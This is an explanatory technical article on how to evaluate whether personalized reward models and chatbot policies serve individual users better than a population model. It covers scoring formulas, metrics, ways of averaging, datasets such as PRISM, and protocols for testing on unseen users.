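# Measuring whether personalized reward models and policies serve individual users better

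## What a personalized reward model must be shown to do

Companies train chatbots partly on human judgments, in which people read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a program that scores a response to a prompt by how much people would like it. Further training then pushes the chatbot, called the policy, towards responses with high scores. The usual reward model treats all users alike. A personalized reward model predicts what a particular person will prefer, and a personalized policy writes responses for that person. Whether either one serves people better than a single good model for everyone has to be tested, and a higher average score is not enough to show it.

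### From comparisons to scores

Nearly all of this work turns comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things from pairwise contests. If x is the prompt, y and y′ are two responses, and r is the reward model's score, the formula gives the probability that a person prefers y:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all comparisons, where y⁺ is the response the person chose. The loss for a comparison is 0.13 if the chosen response leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two.

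The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the scores have no absolute meaning. Adding five points to every response's score for one user would not change any prediction. If a response scores higher for one user than for another, that does not show that the first user likes it more, so evaluations are based on which response scores higher for each user.

The population model r(x, y) learns from everyone's comparisons together. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes this as, in effect, assuming a single user whose preferences are the average of the population's. The personalized model r(x, y, u) adds the user, u, as an input, so it needs the same comparisons plus a label showing who made each one.

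Methods differ in how u gets in. The most literal approach trains a separate model on each user's own comparisons, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, found it a strong baseline. Another learns an embedding for each user, a list of numbers that a shared model reads along with the prompt. A third, which Barreto and colleagues use, gives everyone the same K reward functions φ₁ to φ_K and learns only how much weight each user puts on each:

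r(x, y, u) = w_u1 φ₁(x, y) + … + w_uK φ_K(x, y)

Developers can also describe the user in the prompt, with a written profile or a few past choices. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses meta-learning, which trains on many users in turn to find initial weights that one or a few small updates on a new user's comparisons can turn into a good model. Developers can combine these approaches freely, and *One Adapts to Any* applies meta-learning to the kind of weighted sum described above.

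### Why knowing the user can help

The case for personalization has a short mathematical core, which Barreto and colleagues present as a game. A player must send one of two responses, y or y′, to a user drawn at random. Let z be the probability that this user prefers y; it varies from user to user. A player who has to choose before seeing the user can do no better than follow the average, and succeeds with probability max(E[z], 1 − E[z]), where E is the average over users. A player who chooses after seeing the user picks y whenever that user's z is at least one half, and succeeds with probability E[max(z, 1 − z)]. The second player never does worse:

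E[max(z, 1 − z)] ≥ max(E[z], 1 − E[z])

This holds because, for each user, max(z, 1 − z) is at least as large as both z and 1 − z, and averaging over users preserves both inequalities.

One example is a subjective question on which 51% of the audience prefer one answer and 49% the other. Giving everyone the majority's answer leaves 49% of users unhappy every time. Giving the two answers at random, in proportion to their popularity, leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. If each person's preference is firm, so that z is 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, the best choice made without knowing the user succeeds 51% of the time, while the best choice made knowing the user always succeeds.

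Personalization has an advantage only when some users prefer one response and others prefer the other. If z is 0.9 for all users, both sides of the inequality equal 0.9. The two sides can also be equal when users differ in how strongly they prefer the same response. If z is 0.6 for half the users and 0.95 for the other half, y is still the best choice for everyone, and both players succeed 77.5% of the time, which is the average of z.

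A vote count alone can't distinguish users who disagree with each other from users who are nearly indifferent. A 51/49 split could come from two camps with firm and opposite tastes, and knowing the user would then improve prediction accuracy by 49 points. The same split could come from people who each pick y 51% of the time, in which case knowing the user wouldn't help.

The inequality also assumes a player who knows each user's z, whereas a real model has to guess it from a few comparisons. On the 51/49 question with firm preferences, a model that places users in the right camp 60% of the time beats the majority answer. On a question that splits 90/10, it must place them correctly more than 90% of the time, and below 90% it does worse than the majority answer. Barreto and colleagues also find in their learning theory that when users agree, a model able to tell them apart may need more training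 data to reach the same error as one that cannot. In their simulations with 500 new synthetic users, who each liked or disliked 13 features of a text, ten comparisons per user were enough to predict about 70% of choices. This shows that the mechanism can work when users are designed to have stable differences, but not how much real people differ in ways a model can detect.

### The claim and its rivals

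An evaluation must show that the personalized model serves a user better than the best population model would, and that it does so because of information about that user. A reward model serves a user by predicting their choices, and a policy does so by generating responses they prefer.

The word "best" matters because comparison with a weaker model can exaggerate the benefit of personalization. Cai and colleagues tested models on choices by participants in PRISM, a dataset described below. Skywork-Reward V1, a general-purpose reward model that anyone can download, predicted 59.5% of them. A population model trained on the participants' pooled comparisons reached 64.4%, and a personalized model built on the same Skywork model reached 64.9%. The personalized model therefore beat Skywork by 5.4 points, but training on the pooled comparisons accounted for 4.9 of them. Kirk, Liu and colleagues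 (2026) found a similar pattern with policies in *PRISM-X*, where 530 returning PRISM participants talked with several chatbots without knowing which was which. The participants preferred a model fine-tuned to them individually over a generic model and over one that had a description of them in its prompt, but only slightly over a model fine-tuned on everyone's pooled preferences.

Pooled training can produce what looks like personalization. People with different tastes tend to ask different things, as Kirk and colleagues point out, so a population model can learn that certain kinds of prompt call for certain kinds of answer. It will then treat two users differently without any information about them beyond their prompts, so the second half of the claim, "because of information about this user", needs its own evidence.

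A personalized model can score higher for reasons other than personalization. It may be a better model for everyone. The highest PRISM figure in Cai and colleagues, 65.3%, comes from a version built on the newer Skywork-Reward V2, which on its own scores 0.8 points above V1. The population model in the same table appears to use V1, so part of the 0.9-point lead over it may come from the stronger base model. Test data may also have leaked into training, for example when someone writes a user's profile from a full history that includes the choices used in the test.

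Chance is a serious alternative explanation for an apparent gain because each person supplies so little data. If a person has made 19 comparisons and the evaluator holds back half for testing, one choice changes that person's measured accuracy by about ten percentage points. An average across users also doesn't show who benefits. An average gain of one point may mean that every user gained one point, or that one user in twenty gained twenty points and the rest gained nothing.

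### The datasets

How well an evaluation can rule out these rivals depends largely on the data, including the number of raters as well as the number of comparisons. In the error bound that Barreto and colleagues derive, more comparisons from the same raters help only up to a point, and removing the remaining uncertainty about the wider population requires more raters.

PRISM is the most often used dataset of ratings from real people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated 68,371 responses. Participants wrote their own prompts, many of them about values or controversies. In the first turn, they rated up to four responses from different models on a sliding scale. In later turns, they rated two responses from the model they had liked best. Researchers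 convert these ratings into comparisons between responses. Because each participant judged responses to their own prompts, researchers cannot tell directly from the data whether another participant would have chosen differently.

The Community Alignment dataset partly fills that gap. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with at least ten annotators judging each of 2,582 prompts. Because ordinary sampling tends to yield four responses with much the same outlook, they instructed a model to write responses reflecting diverse values. The median annotator supplied 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM. Both medians count turns in which an annotator judged a set of responses. The number of pairs is larger, since choosing one response out of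 four implies three pairwise preferences.

Reddit TL;DR has far more data per person but suits the purpose less well. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gathered 64,832 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. They hired labelers, trained them to agree with the researchers' idea of a good summary and monitored whether they did. The paper's appendix reports that labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time and that only one labeler judged most comparisons. Differences between labelers may reflect skill or care as much as taste.

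Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors enter a prompt, read responses from two unnamed models and vote for one. The votes come from real use, but the site's purpose is to rank models. The size of the dataset depends on the release date.

Two other datasets use simulated users instead of people. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) collects eight responses from strong language models to each of 10,402 open-ended prompts and scores every response with ten existing reward models. A simulated user is a set of weights on those ten scores, so an experimenter can create as many users as needed and have each one judge all 28 pairs of responses to every prompt. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that these users closely resemble people. The P-SOUPS dataset, from *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023), uses GPT-4 as the annotator on 10,000 prompts. GPT-4 judges according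 to one of six instructions, which form three opposed pairs: simple or expert, concise or thorough, and friendly or unfriendly. Choosing one instruction from each pair gives eight possible users, who disagree by design.

*LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) uses records of what people wrote or chose instead of preference comparisons between chatbot responses. Its seven tasks include predicting the stars a customer gave a product and writing a headline in a journalist's style. The model reads the person's earlier items, and the evaluator scores the model's output against what that person actually did. This tests whether a model can imitate someone, which may not be the same as writing what that person would like to read.

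| Dataset | Whose choices | Size | Data per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 real participants | 27,172 turns with rated responses | median 19 turns |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 real annotators | 233,319 comparisons | median 67 |
| Reddit TL;DR | hired, trained labelers | 64,832 comparisons | very uneven |
| Chatbot Arena | real visitors | varies by release | varies by visitor |
| PersonalLLM | simulated, any number | 10,402 prompts with 8 responses each | up to 291,256 pairs |
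| P-SOUPS | GPT-4 in 8 simulated roles | 10,000 prompts | set by the experimenter |
| LaMP | real writers, reviewers and taggers | 7 tasks, each with 3,820 to 20,000 training examples | on average 18 to 287 past items, depending on the task |

*The LaMP figures are for the version that tests on new users.*

Later papers use different subsets of these datasets, so the same dataset name can refer to quite different tests. For Reddit TL;DR, Dong and colleagues list 179,000 samples and keep the five most active annotators, while Cai and colleagues keep 40 annotators with about 3,750 labeled pairs each but train on only 100 or 150 pairs per person. *PAFO* (2026), a study of fairness in personalized reward models, draws 100 PersonalLLM users with 20 samples each, using a setting that concentrates each user's weight on very few of the ten reward models. Zollo and colleagues had already found that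 users cluster tightly around the original reward models at a less concentrated setting, so the 100 users probably represent closer to ten distinct sets of preferences.

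## Per-user accuracy and how to average it

Whichever dataset supplies the test, the evaluation begins with the same measurement. Suppose the evaluator has held back n_u of user u's comparisons from training. In comparison i, the user read two responses to the prompt x_i, chose y_i⁺ and turned down y_i⁻. Per-user accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which the model scores the chosen response higher:

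Acc_u(r) = (1/n_u) Σ_i 1[r(x_i, y_i⁺, u) > r(x_i, y_i⁻, u)]

The term 1[·] equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not, and guessing gives 50% on average. Per-user gain is the personalized model's accuracy minus the population model's, on the same user's same comparisons:

g_u = Acc_u(r_pers) − Acc_u(r_pop)

The result depends heavily on which population model the evaluator subtracts, a choice that belongs with the other controls discussed later.

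Only comparisons on which the two models disagree affect the gain. If the personalized model corrects a of the population model's errors and introduces b new ones, the gain is (a − b)/n_u, where n_u is the user's number of test comparisons. For a user with 20 test comparisons, a personalized model that corrects three errors and introduces two new ones has a gain of 5 percentage points, even though the models disagree on a quarter of the comparisons.

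### Averaging over users or over comparisons

With U users, there are two natural ways to turn individual gains into one number:

average over users = (1/U) Σ_u g_u

average over comparisons = Σ_u n_u g_u / Σ_u n_u

The average over comparisons and the average over users can have opposite signs. Suppose one user has 90 test comparisons and nine others have 10 each. Over many random splits of the data, the first user gains 4 points of accuracy on average and each of the others loses 2. The average over comparisons is (90 × 4 − 90 × 2)/180 = +1 point, while the average over users is (4 − 9 × 2)/10 = −1.4 points. A paper that reported only the first figure would show an improvement, although nine of the ten users got a worse model.

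The difference between the averages equals the covariance between n_u and g_u, divided by the mean number of comparisons per user. In the example that is 43.2/18 = 2.4 points. The averages agree when a user's gain is uncorrelated with their number of comparisons. But evaluators usually split each person's data in fixed proportions, so a user with many test comparisons also has many training comparisons, which give the personalized model more to learn from. Averaging over comparisons will then tend to show a larger gain than averaging over users.

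The average of per-user accuracies is the right headline figure for a claim about serving individuals. However, it counts someone with five test comparisons as much as someone with 500, so proper error bars matter more. Evaluators also need to report the lowest scores separately, because an average doesn't show them.

Recommender-system researchers have long faced the same choice. They often report AUC, the probability that a model scores an item the user liked above one the user did not. *SAILRec* (2026) reports AUC over all samples together, and also UAUC, the unweighted average of each user's AUC, to keep very active users from dominating. *MMBee* (2024) also reports GAUC, which weights each user by the number of items shown to them. But the labels are unreliable. *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems* (2022) found that some software libraries pool all predictions while others average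 over users, and that two of those that average call the result simply "AUC".

Few papers on personalized reward models check whether the choice of average matters. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) checked this in *P-GenRM*, whose model writes a description of the user and a scoring rubric before it scores a response. They sorted their PRISM test samples into groups with similar inferred preferences, ranging in size from 18 to 930 samples. Accuracy was 65.21% averaged over groups and 65.32% averaged over samples.

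Such a small difference shows that the largest groups were not inflating the overall figure. It does not show that the model served all groups equally well, since high and low accuracies could cancel among groups of every size. Group accuracies ran from 58.1% to 75.1%, which is about the spread that chance alone would produce in groups this small. The check is less informative about individuals, because each group pools samples from different people and a high group accuracy can hide a person the model serves badly. The grouping also depends on the model's own interpretation of each user, so the model will group a person it has misinterpreted with people they do not resemble.

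A personalized model's accuracy can be nearly the same under both averages while its gain over a population model differs. The 70-billion-parameter population model that Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained for comparison scored 63.44% averaged over samples but only 60.64% averaged over groups, so the personalized model led by 1.9 points on the first average and 4.6 on the second. This could well happen if the population model was fitted mostly to the large groups. A reader who saw only the average over samples would have underestimated how much personalization helped the small groups.

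Some published tables mix the two averages. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on 38 active Chatbot Arena users. It evaluated VPL and PAL with the code released with each method, which pools all comparisons, and averaged over users for the other six. VPL's code also dropped long examples, leaving 555 of the 571 test comparisons. VPL and PAL trailed the leaders by 15 points or more, too much for the averaging to explain, and both used much smaller language models. But only two or three points separated several of the other methods, and mixing averages could easily reorder methods that close.

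The two ways of averaging give the same result when every user has the same number of test comparisons. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from questions and user histories on a question-and-answer site, has only one query per user, so each user's accuracy is either 0% or 100%. The benchmark can rank models, but it can't show whether a model serves any particular person well.

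### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. A lead of 0.01 points counts the same as a lead of five, and a pair the user rated 90 and 20 counts the same as one rated 55 and 44. Log-loss takes the size of the lead into account. It is the training loss from the previous section, computed on a user's test comparisons:

LogLoss_u(r) = −(1/n_u) Σ_i log σ(r(x_i, y_i⁺, u) − r(x_i, y_i⁻, u))

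If two models each predict seven of a user's ten choices correctly, they have the same accuracy. But if one always gives its favored response a 70% chance and the other always gives it 99%, their log-losses are 0.61 and 1.39. The second model does worse than one that always assigns 50%, which would score 0.69. The first model is calibrated, meaning that the responses it gives a 70% chance win 70% of the time. A calibrated model also assigns probabilities near 50% when a user is nearly indifferent, which accuracy doesn't measure.

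An alternative is the Brier score, the average of (1 − p)², where p is the probability given to the actual choice. It penalizes confident errors less heavily than the log score, as *Judging with Confidence* (2025) notes. The two models score 0.21 and 0.29, compared with 0.25 for constant 50% predictions.

A model may have a poor log-loss simply because its scores are spread too widely. Dividing the second model's scores by about 5.4 would turn its 99% predictions into 70% ones without changing any rankings. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fits one such divisor per model on 11,026 comparisons, then computes log-loss and Brier scores on different ones. Without that step, a difference in log-loss between a personalized and a population model could come entirely from the scale of their scores.

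In an experiment on PRISM, personalization improved rating predictions without changing accuracy. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) used one reward model for everybody and fitted a line for each of 1,394 participants, α_u r + β_u, to convert the model's score r into that participant's rating on PRISM's 100-point scale. The method pulls each line towards the population's, most strongly for people with few ratings. A line with a positive slope never changes which of two responses scores higher, so accuracy was 68.34% with or without personal lines. The typical error in predicting a rating fell by 8.58%, from 25.5 points to 23.3. Log-loss fell by 5.7% on average, but the median change was close to zero and a minority of users accounted for the improvement.

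The drop in rating error does not show how much those users benefited. Personalizing β_u alone cut the error by 7.46%, which was most of the total reduction. But β_u measures how generously a person rates, and it cancels when two responses are compared for the same person, so learning it does not help a chatbot choose what to write for them. Rating error can therefore fall when a model learns something of little use, just as accuracy can fail to rise when a model learns something that matters.

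Accuracy measures need a stated rule for ties. Both Cai and colleagues and Ma and colleagues require the chosen response to score strictly higher, so a tied score counts as an error. A model that gave every response the same score would get 0% under this rule, while random guessing, which is no more informative, would average 50%. Counting ties as half correct would give that model 50% too. If a model ties on 10% of comparisons, its accuracy is five points lower under the strict rule than it would be, on average, with ties broken at random. Users can also be undecided. Xu and colleagues remove tied votes from their Chatbot Arena data, and the version of PRISM that Zhang, Lin and colleagues use drops pairs whose ratings differ by less than 10%. Both steps make sense, but the remaining comparisons are the easier ones.

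Accuracy also says nothing about whether scores are comparable across prompts. Xu and colleagues separate two quantities for each user, where i and j are comparisons drawn independently from that user's test data and r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses:

PairAcc_u = Pr(r_i⁺ > r_i⁻)

GlobalAcc_u = Pr(r_i⁺ > r_j⁻)

PairAcc is per-user accuracy as defined above. GlobalAcc is the fraction of all pairs of chosen and rejected responses, within and across prompts, in which the chosen response scores higher. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses score 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. PairAcc is 1, but GlobalAcc is 3/4 because the second prompt's chosen response scores 1 and the first prompt's rejected response scores 100. Shifting each prompt's scores to average zero gives 0.5 and −0.5 for both prompts, which raises GlobalAcc to 1 and leaves PairAcc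 unchanged.

This matters when a single score has to clear a threshold, for instance to decide whether a response is good enough to show, but not when a developer uses the model to pick the best of several responses to one prompt. Xu and colleagues needed a threshold to label extra training responses that no user had judged. When the scores were not comparable across prompts, adding these responses lowered accuracy for seen users by 2.9 to 6.5 points. With a penalty that kept each pair's average score near zero, adding them raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points. The penalty alone had changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown almost no difference between the two versions. A GlobalAcc below 1 is not always a defect, because a user may reasonably prefer the worse answer to an easy question over the best answer to a hard one.

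### Telling one user from another

A model can predict someone's choices without having learned what is particular to that person. Identification measures test for this by asking whether the model recovered for a user is closer to that user than to anyone else. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, did so with 60 synthetic users whose true preferences they had set themselves. Their method turns each response into a long list of numbers and represents a user's tastes as a direction, v_u, in the space of such lists. The measure is the share of users whose estimated direction v̂_u points more nearly along their own true direction than along any other user's:

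match = (1/U) Σ_u 1[cos(v̂_u, v_u) > cos(v̂_u, v_w) for every other user w]

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when the directions are the same. Random matching would succeed for one user in U, so a match rate is hard to interpret without knowing the number of users.

A model can predict choices well and still fail to identify individual users. The simplest version of Eldagla and colleagues' model gave every user the same direction, either forwards or reversed, so it could only sort the 60 users into two opposed camps. It predicted 89% of held-out choices, but it could have matched at most two users to their own true directions, because everyone in a camp shared one estimated direction, which could be closest to only one user's true direction. In separate runs that varied how much the users differed, their method still matched roughly half of users to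 somebody else.

Such a failure is harmless if the two people want the same things, but it weakens a claim that the model has learned about an individual and not just a broad type of user.

Real people's true preferences are unknown, but an evaluator can split each person's data in two and test whether the halves match. Schneider, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) did this with video-game players in *PlayerEmbed*, matching new recordings of their controller inputs to reference recordings. Averaged over players, they matched 95.0% of recordings to the correct player for 1,000 players used in training and 87.9% for 1,000 others. Preference data carry much less information per person. When Eldagla and colleagues refitted their model to PRISM and Community Alignment, each user's direction stayed close to the population's, and the remaining differences did not reproduce from one fit to the next.

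Passing an identification test also doesn't show that a model can predict what a user prefers. Recognizing a player from button presses, for example, doesn't show which games they enjoy. *Action-On-Item Preference Flow* (2026) describes a similar problem with personalized summaries. The DEGRESS measure scores how responsive a system is to different readers, but it doesn't penalize personalized summaries for being inaccurate. Its successor, PerSEval, multiplies that score by a penalty for inaccuracy.

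### Reporting the population model's accuracy

A gain in accuracy is hard to interpret without the starting accuracy. A two-point gain removes 4% of a model's errors if it started at 52% accuracy and 17% if it started at 88%. Reporting gains as relative percentages adds to the confusion. The 1.4% improvement that Cai and colleagues list for PRISM is the 0.9-point lead over the population model described earlier.

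Reporting absolute accuracy alongside gains also lets readers spot a weak population model. On Reddit TL;DR, with 100 training comparisons per seen user, Cai and colleagues measured 69.6% for their personalized model and 67.8% for their population model, a gain of 1.8 points. Xu and colleagues followed the same protocol and measured 70.0% for the same personalized method but 63.2% for a population model, a gain of 6.8 points. The personalized method did about equally well in both papers, so nearly all the extra gain came from a worse population model. That model scored below Skywork-Reward V2 (64.5%), whose internal representations it used as input.

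A personalized model's accuracy is just as uninformative on its own. Ma and colleagues designed each test pair so that the two responses differed in how well they met one user's stated needs. With no information about the user, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject area. Four fine-tuned personalized models scored between 49% and 68%. Ma and colleagues say models can succeed without user profiles because personal needs overlap with general quality. Consistent with this, their human raters found the rejected responses somewhat less helpful.

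Finally, implausibly high accuracy can reveal a broken test. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code released with LoRe, another personalized reward model, stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a programming-language list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was about 98%, and it fell to about 59% once they formatted both responses alike. The 98% should have raised suspicion by itself, because people's choices can be predicted that accurately only if they are almost perfectly consistent.

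## Testing on new comparisons and on new users

A personalized model can predict choices better than the population model for users whose comparisons it learned from, but worse for new users. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) tested PReF, which gives each user their own weighted sum of shared reward functions, on simulated PersonalLLM users with very diverse tastes. PReF correctly predicted 94.4% of seen users' new choices, compared with 90.3% for the population model. For unseen users, PReF predicted 81.1% correctly and the population model 90.5%.

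### What each split holds out

Most evaluations test on new comparisons from users seen in training. The evaluator trains the model on some of each person's comparisons and tests it on the rest. A good result supports the claim that the model learned something about these people that carries over to choices outside the training data. It doesn't show how well the model will work for new users.

To test a method on new users, the evaluator keeps some people out of training, gives the model a small support set of comparisons from each of them, and tests it on their other comparisons. Success means that the method can learn a new user's preferences from a few choices. For a service whose users mostly join after training, this is the most important evidence.

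Testing unseen users with no support set measures how well a model serves people who have just started using it. With only the prompt as input, the model has to treat all new users alike, so the result reflects the shared part of the model. Some evaluators supply a written description of the user in place of comparisons. Ma and colleagues trained personalized models on Chatbot Arena data, with a generated persona for each user, and tested them on their own benchmark. This test is demanding, but a low score could come from the new people, the new kinds of question or the persona text.

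Holding out whole prompts tests whether a learned preference applies to new questions. Xu and colleagues, for instance, reserved 1,000 of PersonalLLM's prompts for testing. Holding out whole prompts matters when many people judge the same ones, because a comparison can be new for one user even though the model has already trained on other users' judgments of the same pair. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so a new user nearly always brings new prompts too, and the evaluator can't separate the two effects. Community Alignment's shared prompts let evaluators test each combination of old or new user and old or new prompt.

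Training on earlier choices and testing on later ones supports the claim that preferences last. Xu and colleagues come close with Chatbot Arena, where they put each visitor's comparisons in order and use 80% for training and 20% for testing. But if the cut-off date differs from person to person, the training data can include votes that other people cast after the tested person's cut-off. A claim about future performance needs one cut-off date for everybody. Such evidence is scarce. Cai and colleagues assume that preferences stay fixed during adaptation and note that existing benchmarks mostly provide static snapshots.

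Barreto and colleagues give formal names to the distinction between seen and unseen users. Let H be a user drawn at random from the population, Ĥ the set of raters who supplied the training data, and ℓ the model's loss on one of H's comparisons:

intra-user generalization: make E[ℓ | H ∈ Ĥ] small

inter-user generalization: make E[ℓ] small

The first average covers only the raters, and the second covers the whole population. Raters are usually a tiny fraction of that population, so evaluators estimate the second average from unseen users alone.

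A test can look inter-user even though all its raters supplied training data. Barreto and colleagues point out that this was true of the original evaluation of VPL. Before each prediction, the model received two to eight comparisons from a rater, as it would for a new user, but the rater was always one of the four simulated raters used in training. Barreto and colleagues reproduced the test as closely as they could and got 61.6% with their own model, against 61.5% for VPL. Neither result measures how well the models would predict the choices of a new rater.

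### The unseen-user protocol

For a model that adds up shared reward functions with personal weights, the test has five steps:

1. Divide the users at random into a seen and an unseen group.
2. Train on the seen users' comparisons. This produces the reward functions φ₁ to φ_K, collected in a list φ, and a list of weights for each seen user.
3. Freeze φ.
4. For each unseen user, fit only the weights w_u to the support set S_u, by minimizing −Σ_{i∈S_u} log σ(w_u · [φ(x_i, y_i⁺) − φ(x_i, y_i⁻)]).
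5. Score the adapted model and the population model on the user's remaining comparisons, and average the per-user gains.

Freezing φ keeps the shared part from learning about the unseen users. It also matches how a service would work, since retraining a large model for each new customer would be impractical. Step 4 is then ordinary logistic regression with only K unknowns, where K is 32 in the main version of Barreto and colleagues' model and 2 in Cai and colleagues'. Lee and colleagues skip the fitting and use a trained network that turns the support set into weights in a single pass. The drawback of a small K is that a new user who cares about something outside the shared functions will be poorly served however many comparisons they supply.

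The result depends on which people are in the unseen group, because some people are easier to predict than others. Cai and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment 20 times with different splits, each time assigning half the users to the seen group and half to the unseen group, and keeping half of each user's data for testing. On PRISM, their personalized model averaged 64.8% for seen users and 64.9% for unseen users, while the population model averaged 64.3% and 64.2%.

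Their Reddit TL;DR results show why the division into groups needs to be repeated. They divided 40 labelers into two groups of 20 and gave the model 50 comparisons from each unseen labeler. Skywork-Reward V2 wasn't trained on data from any of these people, yet its accuracy on the unseen group had a standard deviation of 0.7 points across divisions, purely because the test data changed. The personalized model's gain on this dataset was less than two points, so a single lucky division could have inflated it considerably. Even repeating the division 20 times only reshuffles the same 40 people, so it can't show how the result would change with 40 others.

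Differences between the groups also make raw accuracies misleading. On Chatbot Arena, Xu and colleagues' method scored 83.0% for seen users and 81.0% for unseen ones. The unseen users were also harder to predict for Skywork-Reward V2, which had trained on neither group and scored 80.3% and 76.9%, so the two-point gap does not show a penalty for being new. The method's gain over the population model was 2.7 points for seen users and 2.9 for unseen users, even though the unseen users had supplied 12 comparisons each and the seen users 25.

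### Accuracy against support-set size

A single result for unseen users describes one support-set size, and the answer can reverse at another. It is better to plot the average gain as a curve:

G(k) = (1/U) Σ_u [Acc_u(r_k) − Acc_u(r_pop)]

Here U is the number of unseen users, r_k is the model after adapting to k of user u's comparisons, and r_pop is the unadapted population model. The height of the curve at k is the benefit of personalization after k comparisons. The curve crosses zero at the number of comparisons a new user must make before personalization helps.

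Barreto and colleagues' simulation shows why zero should represent the population model's performance and not random guessing. Its users liked or disliked each of 13 features, including a response's length and its share of adverbs, and preferred the response with the higher total across those features. Each user had a 70% chance of liking a feature, so two users disagreed about it 42% of the time. The model learned from 60 raters and then adapted to 500 new ones, with about 100 test comparisons per user. The population model scored 62.6%, while random guessing would score about 50%.

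| Comparisons in support set | Accuracy after adapting | Gain over population model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | −7.8 points |
| 3 | 57.5% | −5.1 |
| 5 | 58.9% | −3.7 |
| 10 | 70.5% | +7.9 |
| 30 | 76.6% | +14.0 |
| 50 | 77.7% | +15.1 |
| 90 | 79.0% | +16.4 |

With up to five comparisons, these newcomers would have been better off without personalization. Barreto and colleagues remark that accuracy is above chance even after one comparison, but the relevant baseline is the population model, which a service would use instead of guessing at random. Many combinations of 13 likes and dislikes can explain a handful of choices, and the weights come from the newcomer's comparisons alone, so those few choices have to replace all the population model's information about people in general. Other methods reduce the problem by starting from weights that suit most users or by penalizing departures from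 the population's preferences.

The curve also needs a point at k = 0 for the personalized method, since its shared part may be better than the population model before it learns anything about the user. On PRISM, Lee and colleagues tested support sets of one to nine comparisons, and their method's lead over its closest competitor was largest, at 1.9%, with one comparison. Because a single choice reveals little about a person, much of that lead may come from a better shared model, which would fit their explanation that the method draws on patterns common to many users. A test with no comparisons would have shown whether it does.

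The same simulation shows how much adaptation depends on the earlier training. When Barreto and colleagues refitted only the last layer of the trained population model to ten comparisons from each new user, accuracy was 62.9%, practically unchanged. The population model had learned its features without information about who made each choice, and those features apparently didn't capture how users differed. Training on more raters helped. Both models did worse when the training raters came from a population with a different mix of tastes from the new users', and the drop was larger for the population model. Randomly splitting one dataset's users doesn't test for such a mismatch, because the held-out users were recruited the same way as the training users.

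### Adapting to simulated and real newcomers

Dong and colleagues gave several methods 30, 100 or 300 comparisons from new simulated PersonalLLM users. The population model scored 74%. GPO, a network trained across many users to predict a person's choices from their earlier ones, scored 83% with 30 comparisons and 85% with 100 or 300. A separate reward model trained on the new user's full data, around 100,000 comparisons, also scored 85%.

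Simpler methods did not help. Training the population model further on the new user's comparisons lowered its accuracy to 71% with 30 comparisons and 72% with 300. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user gave 73% to 75%. Depending on the method, the same 30 comparisons raised accuracy by nine points or lowered it by three, so one method's failure to adapt doesn't prove there was nothing to learn.

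That caution applies to the least encouraging result with real people. Eldagla and colleagues wrote each user's weights as w_u = w̄ + δ_u, where w̄ is shared by all users and δ_u is personal. Setting δ_u to zero gives exactly the population model, so any difference in accuracy comes from the personal part. They trained on 140 Community Alignment users, then froze all shared parameters and learned only δ_u for 60 other users.

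The shared part predicted 66.6% of these new users' choices, compared with 63.8% for the downloaded reward model underneath it. Adapting to the individual then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with 5 comparisons, 1.1 with 10, 0.3 with 25 and 0.5 with 50. There was no sign of a benefit in any of these four cases, but the losses are too uncertain to establish that adaptation does harm. With 5 comparisons, the spread across three runs was as large as the loss. The personal part made little difference for seen users either, since removing it changed their accuracy by less than a tenth of a point.

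Too little data is not an obvious explanation. Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference to PRISM's response data by splitting the participants into two groups with opposite preferences about one quality. With 15 comparisons per person, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so their method can detect a strong, simple difference between people from very few choices. They acknowledge that it could still miss preferences that are weaker or take a different form.

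Other methods do produce gains for real new users, but the gains are small. With the same underlying Skywork model, Cai and colleagues' method gained 0.7 points for unseen users on PRISM and 1.2 on Reddit TL;DR. Lee and colleagues tested one method on both simulated and real users, which allows a direct comparison. It raised accuracy from 90.5% to 95.1% for unseen simulated users with very diverse tastes, eliminating almost half of the population model's errors, but only from 60.2% to 61.6% for unseen PRISM participants, eliminating fewer than one error in 25.

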